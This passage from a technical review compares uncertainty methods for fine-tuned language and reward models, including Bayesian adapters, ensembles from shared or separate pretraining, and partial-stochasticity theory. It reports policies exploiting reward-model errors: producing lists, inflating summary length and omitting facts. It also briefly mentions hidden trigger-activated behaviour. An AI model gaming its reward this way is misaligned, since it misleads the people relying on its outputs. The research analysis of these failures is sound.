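and similarly for B. In their main experiments U is 9 × 9, so 81 random numbers determine the main part of an A matrix with 36,864 entries for a layer 4,096 wide. Training learns the matrices T₁ and T₂, which expand U to full size. It also learns a normalising flow, an invertible transformation that bends the Gaussian over U into a more flexible shape. Without the flow, accuracy on OpenBookQA was 79.0% instead of 81.6%, and negative log-likelihood was 0.58 instead of 0.49, though calibration error hardly changed.

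The design adds 0.42 million weights to an adapter with 4.48 million and takes about 1.2 times as long to train. Predicting with four draws took 2.8 times as long as an ordinary prediction, compared with 4.4 times for Laplace-LoRA and 6.3 times for four draws from BLoB. Lin and colleagues also tested models larger than the usual 7 billion weights. With a 14-billion-weight model, the negative log-likelihood of worked solutions to a set of mathematics problems was 0.51, compared with 0.81 for Laplace-LoRA and 1.21 for BLoB. With a 30-billion-weight model, the figures were 0.72, 0.90 and 0.99. Accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning.

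On the six standard tests with Llama-2-7B, Bayesian-LoRA's gains over earlier methods were small and uneven. It had the best negative log-likelihood on four, usually by 0.01 or 0.02. On the small WinoGrande set it scored 0.79, worse than BLoB's 0.63 and the 0.69 that comes from giving both options a 50% chance. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the right answer below 100% and so lowers confidence by itself. Most of their baseline figures are identical to those in the Laplace-LoRA and BLoB papers, so the comparison probably mixes different training recipes.

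The results on unfamiliar subjects give another reason to doubt that a method needs to cover weights throughout the network. On law, Bayesian-LoRA did best with 1.42 (lower is better), but the output-layer version of Laplace-LoRA came second with 1.49, ahead of the version with all adapters at 1.68. On health questions, the three scored 1.20, 1.31 and 1.35, in the same order.

Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, change something else: the amount of noise depends on the input. A small extra network takes the layer's input a and computes a scale κ(a), and each entry of A becomes

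Aᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ(1 + √κ(a) εᵢⱼ)

where εᵢⱼ is standard Gaussian noise. Larger weights therefore get more noise. In the worked example, Aa would have a standard deviation of 0.4 if κ were 0.5, and 0.08 if κ were 0.02. Nobody needs to draw the whole matrix, because Aa is itself Gaussian and has only r entries. Drawing those entries directly gives

h = W₀a + B(Ma + √d ∘ ε), with dᵢ = κ(a) Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ²aⱼ²

which takes about as much computation as an ordinary adapter.

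The noise also improved accuracy. BaLoRA beat an ordinary adapter on all eight reasoning tests with Llama-3-8B and on seven of the eight with Llama-2-7B. With Llama-3-8B, for example, it raised the score on the harder school science questions from 71.2% to 78.6%. These predictions can use the means alone, so the benefit comes from training with noise, as did much of BLoB's. Coscia and colleagues also report that when BaLoRA was used to predict an electronic property of porous crystals, its uncertainty followed the actual errors more closely than the disagreement within an ensemble of adapters did.

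It is less clear that this uncertainty is epistemic. A posterior is a single distribution over weights that does not depend on the input, while BaLoRA has a different distribution for each input. The extra network could learn to raise κ wherever the outcomes are noisy, in which case κ would measure aleatoric uncertainty. The fast formula also draws new noise for every input, so it treats the errors on related questions as independent, and joint predictions become products of single ones. Keeping the same εᵢⱼ for all inputs would allow those errors to be correlated, but would mean giving up the fast formula.

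### What the comparison ensembles shared

Most of these papers claim some advantage over an ensemble, so it matters what kind of ensemble that was.

| Method | Ensemble that served as a baseline |
|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, in the 2026 test | Image networks trained separately from the start |
| Adapter ensemble for LLaMA-13b | Several last layers on the same LLaMA-13b |
| Diverse reward adapters | Ordinary adapters on the same model |
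| POETS | None; the main baseline was a single model |
| Laplace-LoRA | Three adapters on one Llama-2-7B, and three checkpoints from one run |
| BLoB | Three adapters on one Llama-2-7B |
| Bayesian-LoRA | Checkpoints from one run; separately trained adapters appear only in the table of costs |
| BaLoRA | Several adapters on one pretrained model |

BatchEnsemble is the only method in the table that was compared with a full ensemble, and it did clearly worse. That comparison used small image networks, so it does not show that adapters on a language model would also do worse. The other baselines all used a shared backbone, and three overconfident adapters on one Llama-2-7B are not hard to beat. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a much larger spread between pretraining runs, so beating three adapters does not show how a method would compare with three separately pretrained backbones.

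## The case for independently pretrained members

Supporters of separate pretraining think this missing comparison is the one that matters. Copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint all start with its errors, and fine-tuning corrects an error only if the fine-tuning data are relevant to it. The copies can therefore agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is weak evidence that the checkpoint was right.

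A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose a network's error on a question is the sum of three independent parts, each of which averages zero over many questions:

error = c + b + s

Here c is common to every network that the same recipe and data would produce, b depends on the pretraining run, and s depends on the fine-tuning run. Call their variances C, B and S. Averaging M members shrinks only the parts that differ between them, so the average has an expected squared error of

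C + B + S/M for copies of one checkpoint

C + (B + S)/M for separately pretrained networks

The table uses invented values, with C = 1, B = 2 and S = 1.

| Members | Variance between members | Squared error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| One network | – | 4.0 |
| Five copies of one checkpoint | 1 | 3.2 |
| Five separately pretrained networks | 3 | 1.6 |

Adding more copies of one checkpoint could never bring the error below 3, and the variance between copies would stay at 1. Adapter ensembles for reward models, such as the one Zhai and colleagues built, also vary only s. Separately pretrained members share c, so their error has a floor too. The case for separate pretraining depends on B being large compared with S, and it is strongest if C is small.

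### The pretraining basin

In 2020, Behnam Neyshabur and two colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay in the same low-loss region, or basin, of the error landscape. To check whether two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ share a basin, one moves along the straight line between them,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

and measures the accuracy for values of α from 0 to 1. If it never falls well below the accuracy at the two ends, no barrier separates the networks. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, repeated this test with image classifiers and found no significant barriers between fine-tuned copies.

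The finding that fine-tuned copies of a pretrained network share a loss basin is an experimental regularity, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues broke it by raising the learning rate. But *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which relies on the finding to blend the weights of fine-tuned models, states it as a theorem. Separate basins also don't guarantee different predictions. Reordering a layer's neurons moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing any output, and some researchers suspect that independently trained networks would share a basin if their neurons were matched up. A shared basin helps explain why fine-tuned copies are alike, but measuring how alike they are requires comparing their predictions.

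Large language models have basins too. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. Benchmark scores barely changed until the noise reached a certain size, then collapsed. The stable region grew with model size. So a random step out of the basin produces a broken model instead of a different good one. Scores look flat inside the basin partly because each answer is marked only right or wrong. The models' probabilities changed smoothly with the noise, so members from one basin can still differ in confidence.

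### Evidence from image classifiers

*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) compares ensembles whose members differ in fine-tuning with ensembles whose members differ in pretraining. The experiments used 50-layer networks pretrained on a Google collection of 300 million images, and 19 classification tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each.

| What varied between members | Average accuracy |
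|---|---|
| Nothing (one network) | 70.6% |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate | 75.6% |
| Random seed in pretraining | 76.5% |
| Pretraining seed and pretraining data | 76.8% |

The paper's headline gain is 1.2 points (76.8% versus 75.6%), while comparing the two kinds of random seed gives 1.6 points. Both are smaller than the 4.3 points that fine-tuning seeds alone added to a single network, although some of the 4.3 points may come from choosing the members from as many as 60 fine-tuned candidates.

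The gain from varied pretraining was larger on unfamiliar images. On several altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, an ensemble of "experts" pretrained on different subsets of the data was 2.2 points more accurate on average than an ensemble with varied fine-tuning settings. However, most of the experts started as copies of the same general network and then each trained for two more passes over one subset, so they were not pretrained independently. The result suggests that branching late in pretraining can provide useful variety with much less compute than several full runs.

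Sadrtdinov and colleagues had five fully separate pretraining runs for each of two pretraining methods, one using labelled images and the other unlabelled. The table shows the accuracy of five-member ensembles. StarSSE is their method for finding more varied members around one checkpoint.

| Pretraining and task | Ordinary copies of one checkpoint | StarSSE, one checkpoint | Five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
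| Labelled, CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.30% | 86.82% |
| Labelled, scenes | 62.23% | 64.20% | 64.65% |
| Unlabelled, CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 87.63% | 88.10% |
| Unlabelled, scenes | 65.77% | 66.37% | 67.04% |

On the easier CIFAR-10, five checkpoints were only 0.17 points better than one with either kind of pretraining.

When fine-tuned copies are too alike, pushing them further apart can improve the ensemble, but only up to a point. Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested this with snapshot ensembling, which repeatedly raises the learning rate to move a network away from its current position, lowers it so that the network settles, and saves a copy. Small increases gave nearly identical copies. Moderate ones gave an ensemble about as good as separate fine-tuning, and sometimes better. Large ones took the network out of the basin. Each new copy then did worse on test images than the one before, though it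 still fitted the training images, and the ensemble got worse too.

The remedy fails because a fine-tuned network owes much of its performance on new inputs to features it learned from the much larger pretraining dataset. The fine-tuning loss doesn't include that dataset, so nothing in the loss preserves those features once training has moved far from the checkpoint, and the network overfits the small dataset. A second pretraining run can provide different features that also come from the large dataset. Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested only existing methods of exploring the landscape, so they leave open whether a better one could leave the basin without losing the pretrained features.

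StarSSE starts every later member from the first fine-tuned network, so the members don't drift further away with each cycle. It closed between 39% and 81% of the gaps in the table. But it was less accurate than an ensemble of ordinary fine-tuned copies on artificially corrupted photographs, so the extra variety did not help with unfamiliar inputs.

Most users have only one checkpoint. *Ex Uno Pluria* (Nam and Lee, 2024) points out that pretraining is so expensive that developers rarely release several copies of a model. Its method makes an ensemble from one network by randomly rounding each weight up or down to a coarse grid. With ten members and four-bit weights, a measure of disagreement among the members was 0.489 for an image classifier with 6 million weights and only 0.037 for one with 307 million. The larger network's ensemble still improved slightly on the original network, but its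 members were very similar.

### Reward models from one checkpoint

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already encountered the problem in language models. They copied a pretrained model with 417 million weights, gave each copy a new random output layer, and fine-tuned the whole copy on people's choices between two summaries. They trained each copy on a random half of the comparisons and gave those comparisons double weight.

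They first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label. The system repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one the members disagreed on most, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

To test whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving trained another reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They trained new ensembles on some of the labels generated from this model, then compared each ensemble's variance with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty would not reach 1, but 0.36 is still weak. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, so a calibration test alone would not have exposed the problem.

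Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared checkpoint had made the members too similar, and suggested pretraining several language models. They didn't test this, so their experiment doesn't establish why the uncertainty was poor. The labels were also noisy. Even with the full dataset, a reward model of this size agreed with people only about 62% of the time.

The 2026 experiment by Asghari and colleagues partly reverses this result, because choosing comparisons by disagreement on one backbone beat choosing them at random. Such disagreement can help choose what to label, even if it doesn't reveal errors in the backbone itself.

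People can also easily overlook how much such members share. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes training ten heads on a frozen Gemma-2B as simulating ten independent reward models, although all ten heads use the same features.

### Five pretraining runs, five fine-tunings of each

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the comparison that Gleave and Irving had called for. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights). The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned every checkpoint five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging the helpfulness of an assistant's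 replies, and checking whether news summaries were faithful to the article.

On new examples similar to the training data, the 25 models performed almost identically. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The differences appeared when Eisenstein and colleagues used the models to select answers.

In best-of-n selection, a language model generates n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. This favours good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates, and a larger n gives more chances for such errors. The next table shows the average scores of summaries chosen with n = 64, both from the reward model that chose them and from the other reward models.

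| Model size | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At the largest size, the model that chose a summary scored it 0.53 higher than models from other pretraining runs did, but only 0.25 higher than models from the same run did. Comparison within the same run therefore detected 47% of the excess. For the two smaller sizes, the share was 27% and 29%. On helpfulness, with 32 answers to choose from, it was 36%, 48% and 59% from the smallest size to the largest. Comparison within a run thus missed a good part of the excess at every size, but a smaller part in the largest models.

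Given the same 16 candidate summaries, two of the largest reward models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a checkpoint and 40% if they didn't, compared with 6% by chance. Disagreement grew when the researchers trained a language model to earn high rewards, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs.

Eisenstein and colleagues next built ensembles of five models each. Human comparisons don't determine the constant that each member adds to all its scores for a question, so the researchers added a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. They then used a larger T5 reward model to measure how often the answer with the highest average score beat an answer from the original language model.

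| Task and model size | Single reward model | Five copies of one checkpoint | Five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On summaries at the largest model size, an ensemble of separately pretrained members scored 4.7 points higher than a single model. Differences in fine-tuning accounted for 2.0 of those points. On helpfulness, they accounted for 2.6 of the 3.7 points gained.

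The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Ensembles with separately pretrained members again did better on summaries. On helpfulness, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, though both clearly beat single models.

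Separate pretraining helped most where over-optimisation was severe. One experiment used the smallest reward models to train an assistant to be helpful, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The larger T5 model then scored the assistant's answers. At a penalty weight of 0.05, the average score was 1.75 when the training signal came from five pretraining runs, 1.50 when it came from copies of one checkpoint, and 1.03 when it came from a single model. Halving the penalty weight lowered these scores to 1.22, 0.04 and −0.35.

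Simply averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as more cautious rules, such as subtracting the scores' standard deviation from the average. On summaries at the largest size, the simple average gave a win rate of 90.0%, and subtracting the standard deviation gave 89.5%. Separate pretraining thus helped mainly because averaging cancelled more errors. The experiment gives weaker evidence that disagreement between pretraining runs is a good warning signal.

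### Errors that all the members shared

Even the ensembles from separate pretraining runs rewarded some undesirable behavior. In the human comparisons on helpfulness, about 8% of the preferred answers and 8% of the rejected ones were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers were lists, and training against any one of three of the five members had the same effect. On Reddit posts, training doubled the length of the summaries and of the longest passage copied from the post. Summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate this exploitation of reward errors.

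In the simple model of errors, these shared habits belong to c. The members had the same architecture, source of web text and human comparisons. People slightly preferred longer summaries, for example, and every member extended that preference to lengths far beyond those in the data. Changing the pretraining seed doesn't change the comparisons from which the models learned this preference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that epistemic neural networks may fail in the same way.

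### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The T5 experiment is old, and its largest model was small by current standards. Later studies haven't repeated its design with modern reward models, but they test parts of the argument.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (November 2026), Yang and Park used networks small enough to pretrain 278 times. The pretraining text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave their coordinates. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. The cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the main test mixed the two groups.

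The 278 networks had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. When the researchers fine-tuned seven of them with 14 different seeds each, accuracy varied much less between seeds, except for networks of middling quality. Accuracy on questions like the fine-tuning examples was a poor predictor of failure on the mixed test. The median was 89%, and networks that failed the mixed test often did just as well on these questions as the others. The features from pretraining were a cause of the difference in mixed accuracy. Copying a good network's internal features into two poor ones raised their mixed accuracy to 27% and 28%, while training them to imitate its outputs left them at 7%.

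This strongly supports a large b, but it also shows a limit of small ensembles. Only 15 of the 278 networks reached 30% on the mixed test, so five random pretraining runs would have a 76% chance of including no network that good. Yang and Park measured accuracy, not agreement, so copies of a poor network may have given different wrong answers, and their disagreement would then have been a warning.

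They found similar differences between public pretraining runs of Pythia, a family of small language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also used to measure spread between seeds. After different runs of a 410-million-weight model were fine-tuned on invented facts, their accuracy on questions that required combining two facts ranged from 30% to 54%.

Differences between model families also survive fine-tuning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Two of these, one from each family, came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons. When they scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.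 Across 54 such prompts, the Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships.

Christian and colleagues then trained rank-32 adapters on both families with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two. Several adapters on Llama alone would probably all have shared the Llama preference. But these families differ in their data and design as well as their seeds, so the result supports combining different families more directly than repeating one pretraining run.

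*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tested whether reward models favour one group of people over another when a short prefix to the text changes. The base models had distinct biases, but training on human comparisons made those biases similar, and the paper attributes the final biases mainly to that training. This weakens the case for separate pretraining, but it doesn't strengthen the case for methods that need less compute, because neither kind of ensemble would reveal a bias that all its members learned from the same comparisons.

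Using models from different developers doesn't make errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer or architecture increased the agreement by only a few percentage points. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since many models can choose the same tempting wrong option, or the same correct option that the answer key marks as wrong.

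Anyone can download models from several families and combine their predictions without paying for another pretraining run. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed, so the models one would most want in an ensemble are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

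## What a small random part can express when the rest is frozen

The experiments with separate pretraining suggest that backbones differ in ways that matter, but they don't show that a small random part can't represent those differences. Sharma and colleagues gave the strongest theoretical argument that it could, by proving that a network with only a few random weights can reproduce almost any pattern of randomness in its output, provided the remaining weights can be set freely.

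### One random number per output

The proof starts from a result in probability theory called the noise outsourcing lemma. Suppose an output y depends partly on an input x and partly on chance. The lemma moves all the chance into a separate random number η, which comes from a standard Gaussian distribution and has nothing to do with x. A fixed function, the generator, then combines the two:

y = f̃(η, x)

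For example, suppose y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and x. Draw η from a standard Gaussian, and let F(η) be the share of that Gaussian below η. F(η) is then uniform between 0 and 1, so y = x·F(η) has the right distribution for every x. If x is 10, a draw of η = 0 gives y = 5, and η = 1 gives y = 8.4. The generator x·F(η) is deterministic, so a network with ordinary fixed weights can learn it.

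The theorem applies to inputs from a bounded region and to outputs with a continuous generator. For any error ε > 0 and any limit λ on the size of the noise, a wide enough network has some setting θ of its fixed weights for which

|f(η, x; θ) − f̃(η, x)| < ε

for every x in the region and every η up to size λ. One random number per output is usually enough. It can enter as a random bias, which is a constant added to one unit in a hidden layer. Training doesn't have to learn its distribution, because the fixed weights do all the shaping.

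The proof has two steps. In the first, the layer with the random biases passes on both the noise and the input without loss. ReLU units turn negative numbers into zero, but a pair of them can still carry any number if one receives x and the other −x. When x is −3, the pair outputs 0 and 3, and subtracting the second from the first recovers −3. The random biases also pass through unchanged if their mean is high enough to keep them positive over the range that the theorem covers. In the second step, the later layers use both η and x to approximate f̃. This is possible because f̃ is continuous, and by the universal approximation theorem a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function of its inputs.

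Making every weight random can break the first step, because noise on all the weights of a layer of limited width may prevent later layers from recovering x. Sharma and colleagues showed this on a synthetic curve, where a network with one random bias could reproduce the curve's average but one in which every weight had a standard deviation of at least 0.25 could not. *Partially Stochastic Infinitely Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) extends the theorem to networks in which a continuous process replaces the stack of separate layers.

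### Experiments with fewer random weights

Sharma and colleagues then compared partly random networks with fully random ones on eight datasets, using four ways of approximating the posterior. They found no systematic benefit from making all the weights random.

With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small regression problems, predictions improved as more weights became random, then levelled off. When the test examples came from a gap in the training data, adding more random weights eventually made predictions worse. With a Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10, a network with random weights only in its input and output layers slightly outperformed one with random weights everywhere, although it had 900 times fewer random weights. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through during further training at a high learning rate. Applying it only to the input layer and the first block gave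 better results than applying it to the whole network, which took 11 times as much memory.

The fourth method was variational inference, which learns the spread during training, as BLoB does for adapters.

| Random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.61% | 0.187 | 79.33% | 0.862 |
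| All | 94.69% | 0.214 | 77.68% | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.70% | 0.187 | 79.49% | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 95.60% | 0.189 | 78.92% | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 95.59% | 0.168 | 79.00% | 0.834 |

The fully random network did worse than an ordinary network with no random weights, so this comparison mainly shows that the approximation is poor when it covers millions of weights. The random output layer, the most common choice in practice, was also no better than the ordinary network.

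The best subset of weights to make random differed between methods. Of the six partial versions of SWAG that the researchers list, only one beat the fully random network on heavily corrupted images. They found that some small subset usually works as well as making all the weights random, but an engineer still has to identify that subset.

Better sampling might have helped the fully random networks, so Sharma and colleagues also examined the most thorough sampling run available, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference run on CIFAR-10. Its three chains all chose the same class for 90% of ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60% under some kinds of image corruption. Resampling within a single chain gave at least 94% agreement, so the small number of samples doesn't explain the disagreement between chains. Even this run evidently didn't cover the whole posterior, so with current methods we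 can't justify a fully random network by claiming that it gives the true Bayesian answer.

These results are good evidence against making every weight random around one trained network. They don't test pretraining directly, because in each experiment the fixed weights came from training on the same task as the random ones. The experiments also didn't include separately trained networks in the comparison. The researchers say that their partly random networks don't approximate the full Bayesian average, and claim only that they predict as well.

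### What changes when the backbone is frozen

The theorem guarantees that a suitable setting of the fixed weights exists. But someone using a frozen backbone can't search for it, because pretraining has already set most of those weights for another purpose, such as predicting the next word.

How much of the theorem still holds depends on where the noise enters. If it enters after the backbone, in a trainable head with hidden layers, the proof still works with the features φ(x) in place of x. The head can then produce any distribution with a continuous generator, as long as the distribution depends on the input only through φ(x). If the noise enters earlier, through adapters, the layers after it are frozen apart from small corrections. Those layers can't be made into an arbitrary f̃, so the second step of the proof fails. Adapters may still express a great deal, but we can't use the theorem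 to determine how much.

Sharma and colleagues' theorem excludes networks in which only the last layer is random. A Gaussian distribution over last-layer weights always gives a Gaussian output, so it can't represent, for instance, a journey time of either 20 minutes or an hour. The theorem makes an exception for classification because an ordinary classifier already outputs a probability for each class, and a single random draw from those probabilities gives the right distribution of labels. In classification, a point estimate of the weights therefore satisfies the theorem, so satisfying it can't be evidence that a method captures uncertainty about the weights.

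The theorem concerns only the distribution of one output given one input. As with the fair coin and the trick coin, that distribution can be the same whether the outcome is really random or the network lacks data. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) adapts the theorem to generative adversarial networks, which turn random numbers into outputs such as pictures of faces. Such a network produces a different face for each random number because faces vary, not because there is doubt about its weights.

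The theorem can also be read more generously, in favor of partial methods. Each fixed value of η, like an epinet's index, gives one complete function of x, so a network that approximates f̃ everywhere approximates the whole family of functions, including how their predictions vary together. With enough freely chosen weights and a suitable generator, a few random numbers could represent the disagreement among a thousand pretrained backbones. But building such a network would require knowing what those backbones predict. Training data with one outcome per input don't provide this information, and the theorem gives no method for obtaining it.

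### Two inputs with the same features

For a small part that sits on top of a frozen backbone, the limit is easy to prove. Let s be any setting of that part, and g its output. If two inputs have the same features, φ(x₁) = φ(x₂), then

g(φ(x₁), s) = g(φ(x₂), s)

for every s. The two predictions are equal in every random draw, so their difference has a variance of zero. This holds for a Bayesian last layer, for any number of heads, and for an epinet that takes only the backbone's features and a random index as input. The prior makes no difference, and neither does the amount of fine-tuning data.

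In the following invented example, four heads score a correct answer and a flattering one that have the same features. The correct answer should score 1 and the flattering one −1.

| Head | Correct answer | Flattering answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The scores vary across heads with a standard deviation of 0.34, but each head gives the answers equal scores. The differences in the last column are therefore all zero, although the true difference is 2, and any additional heads would also give a difference of zero.

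Exact ties like this hardly ever occur in language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely have different features at the last token. The features are smooth functions of the weights, and the weights that give two particular prompts the same features form a set of zero volume. Random starting weights fall outside that set with probability one, and the proof shows that gradient descent doesn't move a network into it. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same features. The proof doesn't cover models with rounded weights or some kinds of non-smooth unit.

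Features can also differ but be very close. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that for some pairs of texts that differ only at the end, the gap between their final features shrinks as the texts get longer, until it is smaller than the computer's rounding error. The paper also reports measurements of this effect in Gemma 7B. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) inserted similar words, such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" or the years 1847 and 1849, into the same sentences and compared their features in a model with a billion weights. The features stayed close through most of the network and separated only in the last few layers. For numbers, they remained fairly close even at the end.

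Jaiswal and colleagues also prove what closeness costs. Suppose the features are a distance δ apart, the next module stretches distances by at most a factor L, and the correct outputs are a distance C apart. The module's outputs can then differ by at most Lδ, so the error on at least one of the two inputs is no smaller than

(C − Lδ)/2

They state this for layers inside a language model, but the same argument applies to a head. In the example above, C is 2, so if δ is 0.01 and L is 20, at least one score is off by 0.9 or more, however many weights the head has. A larger L would allow a smaller error, but it would also magnify irrelevant differences between inputs.

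If each weight in a Bayesian linear head has a prior standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two scores has a prior standard deviation of only 0.01. The true difference of 2 is 200 standard deviations from zero, so the prior assigns almost all its probability to the two answers being about equally good. Fine-tuning examples reduce the standard deviation further. They can move the estimate in the right direction, but only if they include many comparisons that depend on this distinction.

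For language models, then, the limit is a matter of degree. The final features nearly always contain the information, and a head can use it if the fine-tuning data show that it matters. Without such data, heads that favour smooth functions will each give nearly the same score to two inputs that the backbone has placed close together.

### Questions the fine-tuning data don't cover

Adapters avoid this limit because they change the features. However, they work less well for questions that depend on weights the fine-tuning data carry no information about.

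Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, proved the relevant result for networks trained from scratch. Take a weight w whose prior doesn't depend on the other weights, u, and suppose that changing w has no effect on any prediction for the training data. Bayes' rule then gives

p(w, u | D) ∝ p(D | u) p(u) p(w)

The data D appear only in the factor for u, so the posterior for w is simply its prior.

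Izmailov and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to it never affect the output during training, and a Bayesian sampler draws them at random from the prior. If a new image has noise in its corners, those random weights affect the output. They show that the same thing happens whenever the training inputs don't vary along some direction, even if no single pixel is always black. This helps explain why Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worse than a deep ensemble on corrupted photographs. On CIFAR-10, the sampler was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on clean test images, but on heavily pixelated ones its accuracy was only 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

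With adapters, the prior is centred on a correction of zero, which leaves the backbone unchanged. So wherever the posterior returns to the prior, the average prediction returns to the backbone's prediction.

For example, a frozen backbone might compute x₁ + 3x₂, while the adapter adds a correction to each weight. Each correction has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Fine-tuning uses 50 examples, all with the input (1, 0), whose answers average 2 with a noise variance of 1. The first correction then has a posterior precision of 4 + 50 = 54 and a mean of 50/54 ≈ 0.93. The data provide no information about the second correction because x₂ is 0 in every example.

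| Input | Correct output | Backbone alone | Average over adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1.93 ± 0.14 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 3 | 3 ± 0.5 |

The adapters correct the backbone's error on the familiar input but not on the unfamiliar one, where the correct output is eight standard deviations from the predicted mean. A million more examples at (1, 0) would not change the second row. If a second pretraining run had produced the function x₁ − x₂, the same fine-tuning would have given −1 ± 0.5 on that row.

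The adapters do give more uncertainty on the unfamiliar input, as supporters want, but the figure of 0.5 is the width of the prior, which the engineer chose. A prior standard deviation of 4 would bring the correct output within range. It would also add just as much uncertainty to unfamiliar questions that the backbone answers correctly, so the extra width doesn't help identify which of the backbone's answers are wrong.

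Narrowing the prior has the opposite drawback. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with very little variance along directions in which the training inputs don't vary, and it makes their networks considerably more accurate on noisy images. This prior is sensible for corner pixels, which are irrelevant to which digit an image shows. In the adapter example, it would give an answer very close to 3 with almost no reported uncertainty.

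An ensemble of separately trained adapters behaves similarly. If each member adjusts the two corrections directly and a penalty pulls them towards zero, every member leaves the second correction at zero and answers exactly 3. The usual low-rank form leaves some accidental variety. With rank 1, the corrections are ba₁ and ba₂, and training on (1, 0) changes b and a₁ but not a₂, which keeps its random starting value unless the penalty shrinks it. The members' answers therefore scatter around 3, by an amount that depends on the software's initial settings and the size of the correction needed for (1, 0).

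A language model is less clear-cut than this example because every question uses many of the same weights, so fine-tuning on science questions can improve or worsen the answers to law questions. Under the linear approximation that Laplace-LoRA uses, the average moves away from the backbone's answer only to the extent that the new question is sensitive to the same weight changes as the fine-tuning examples. A hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger absent from the fine-tuning data would be an extreme case of little overlap.

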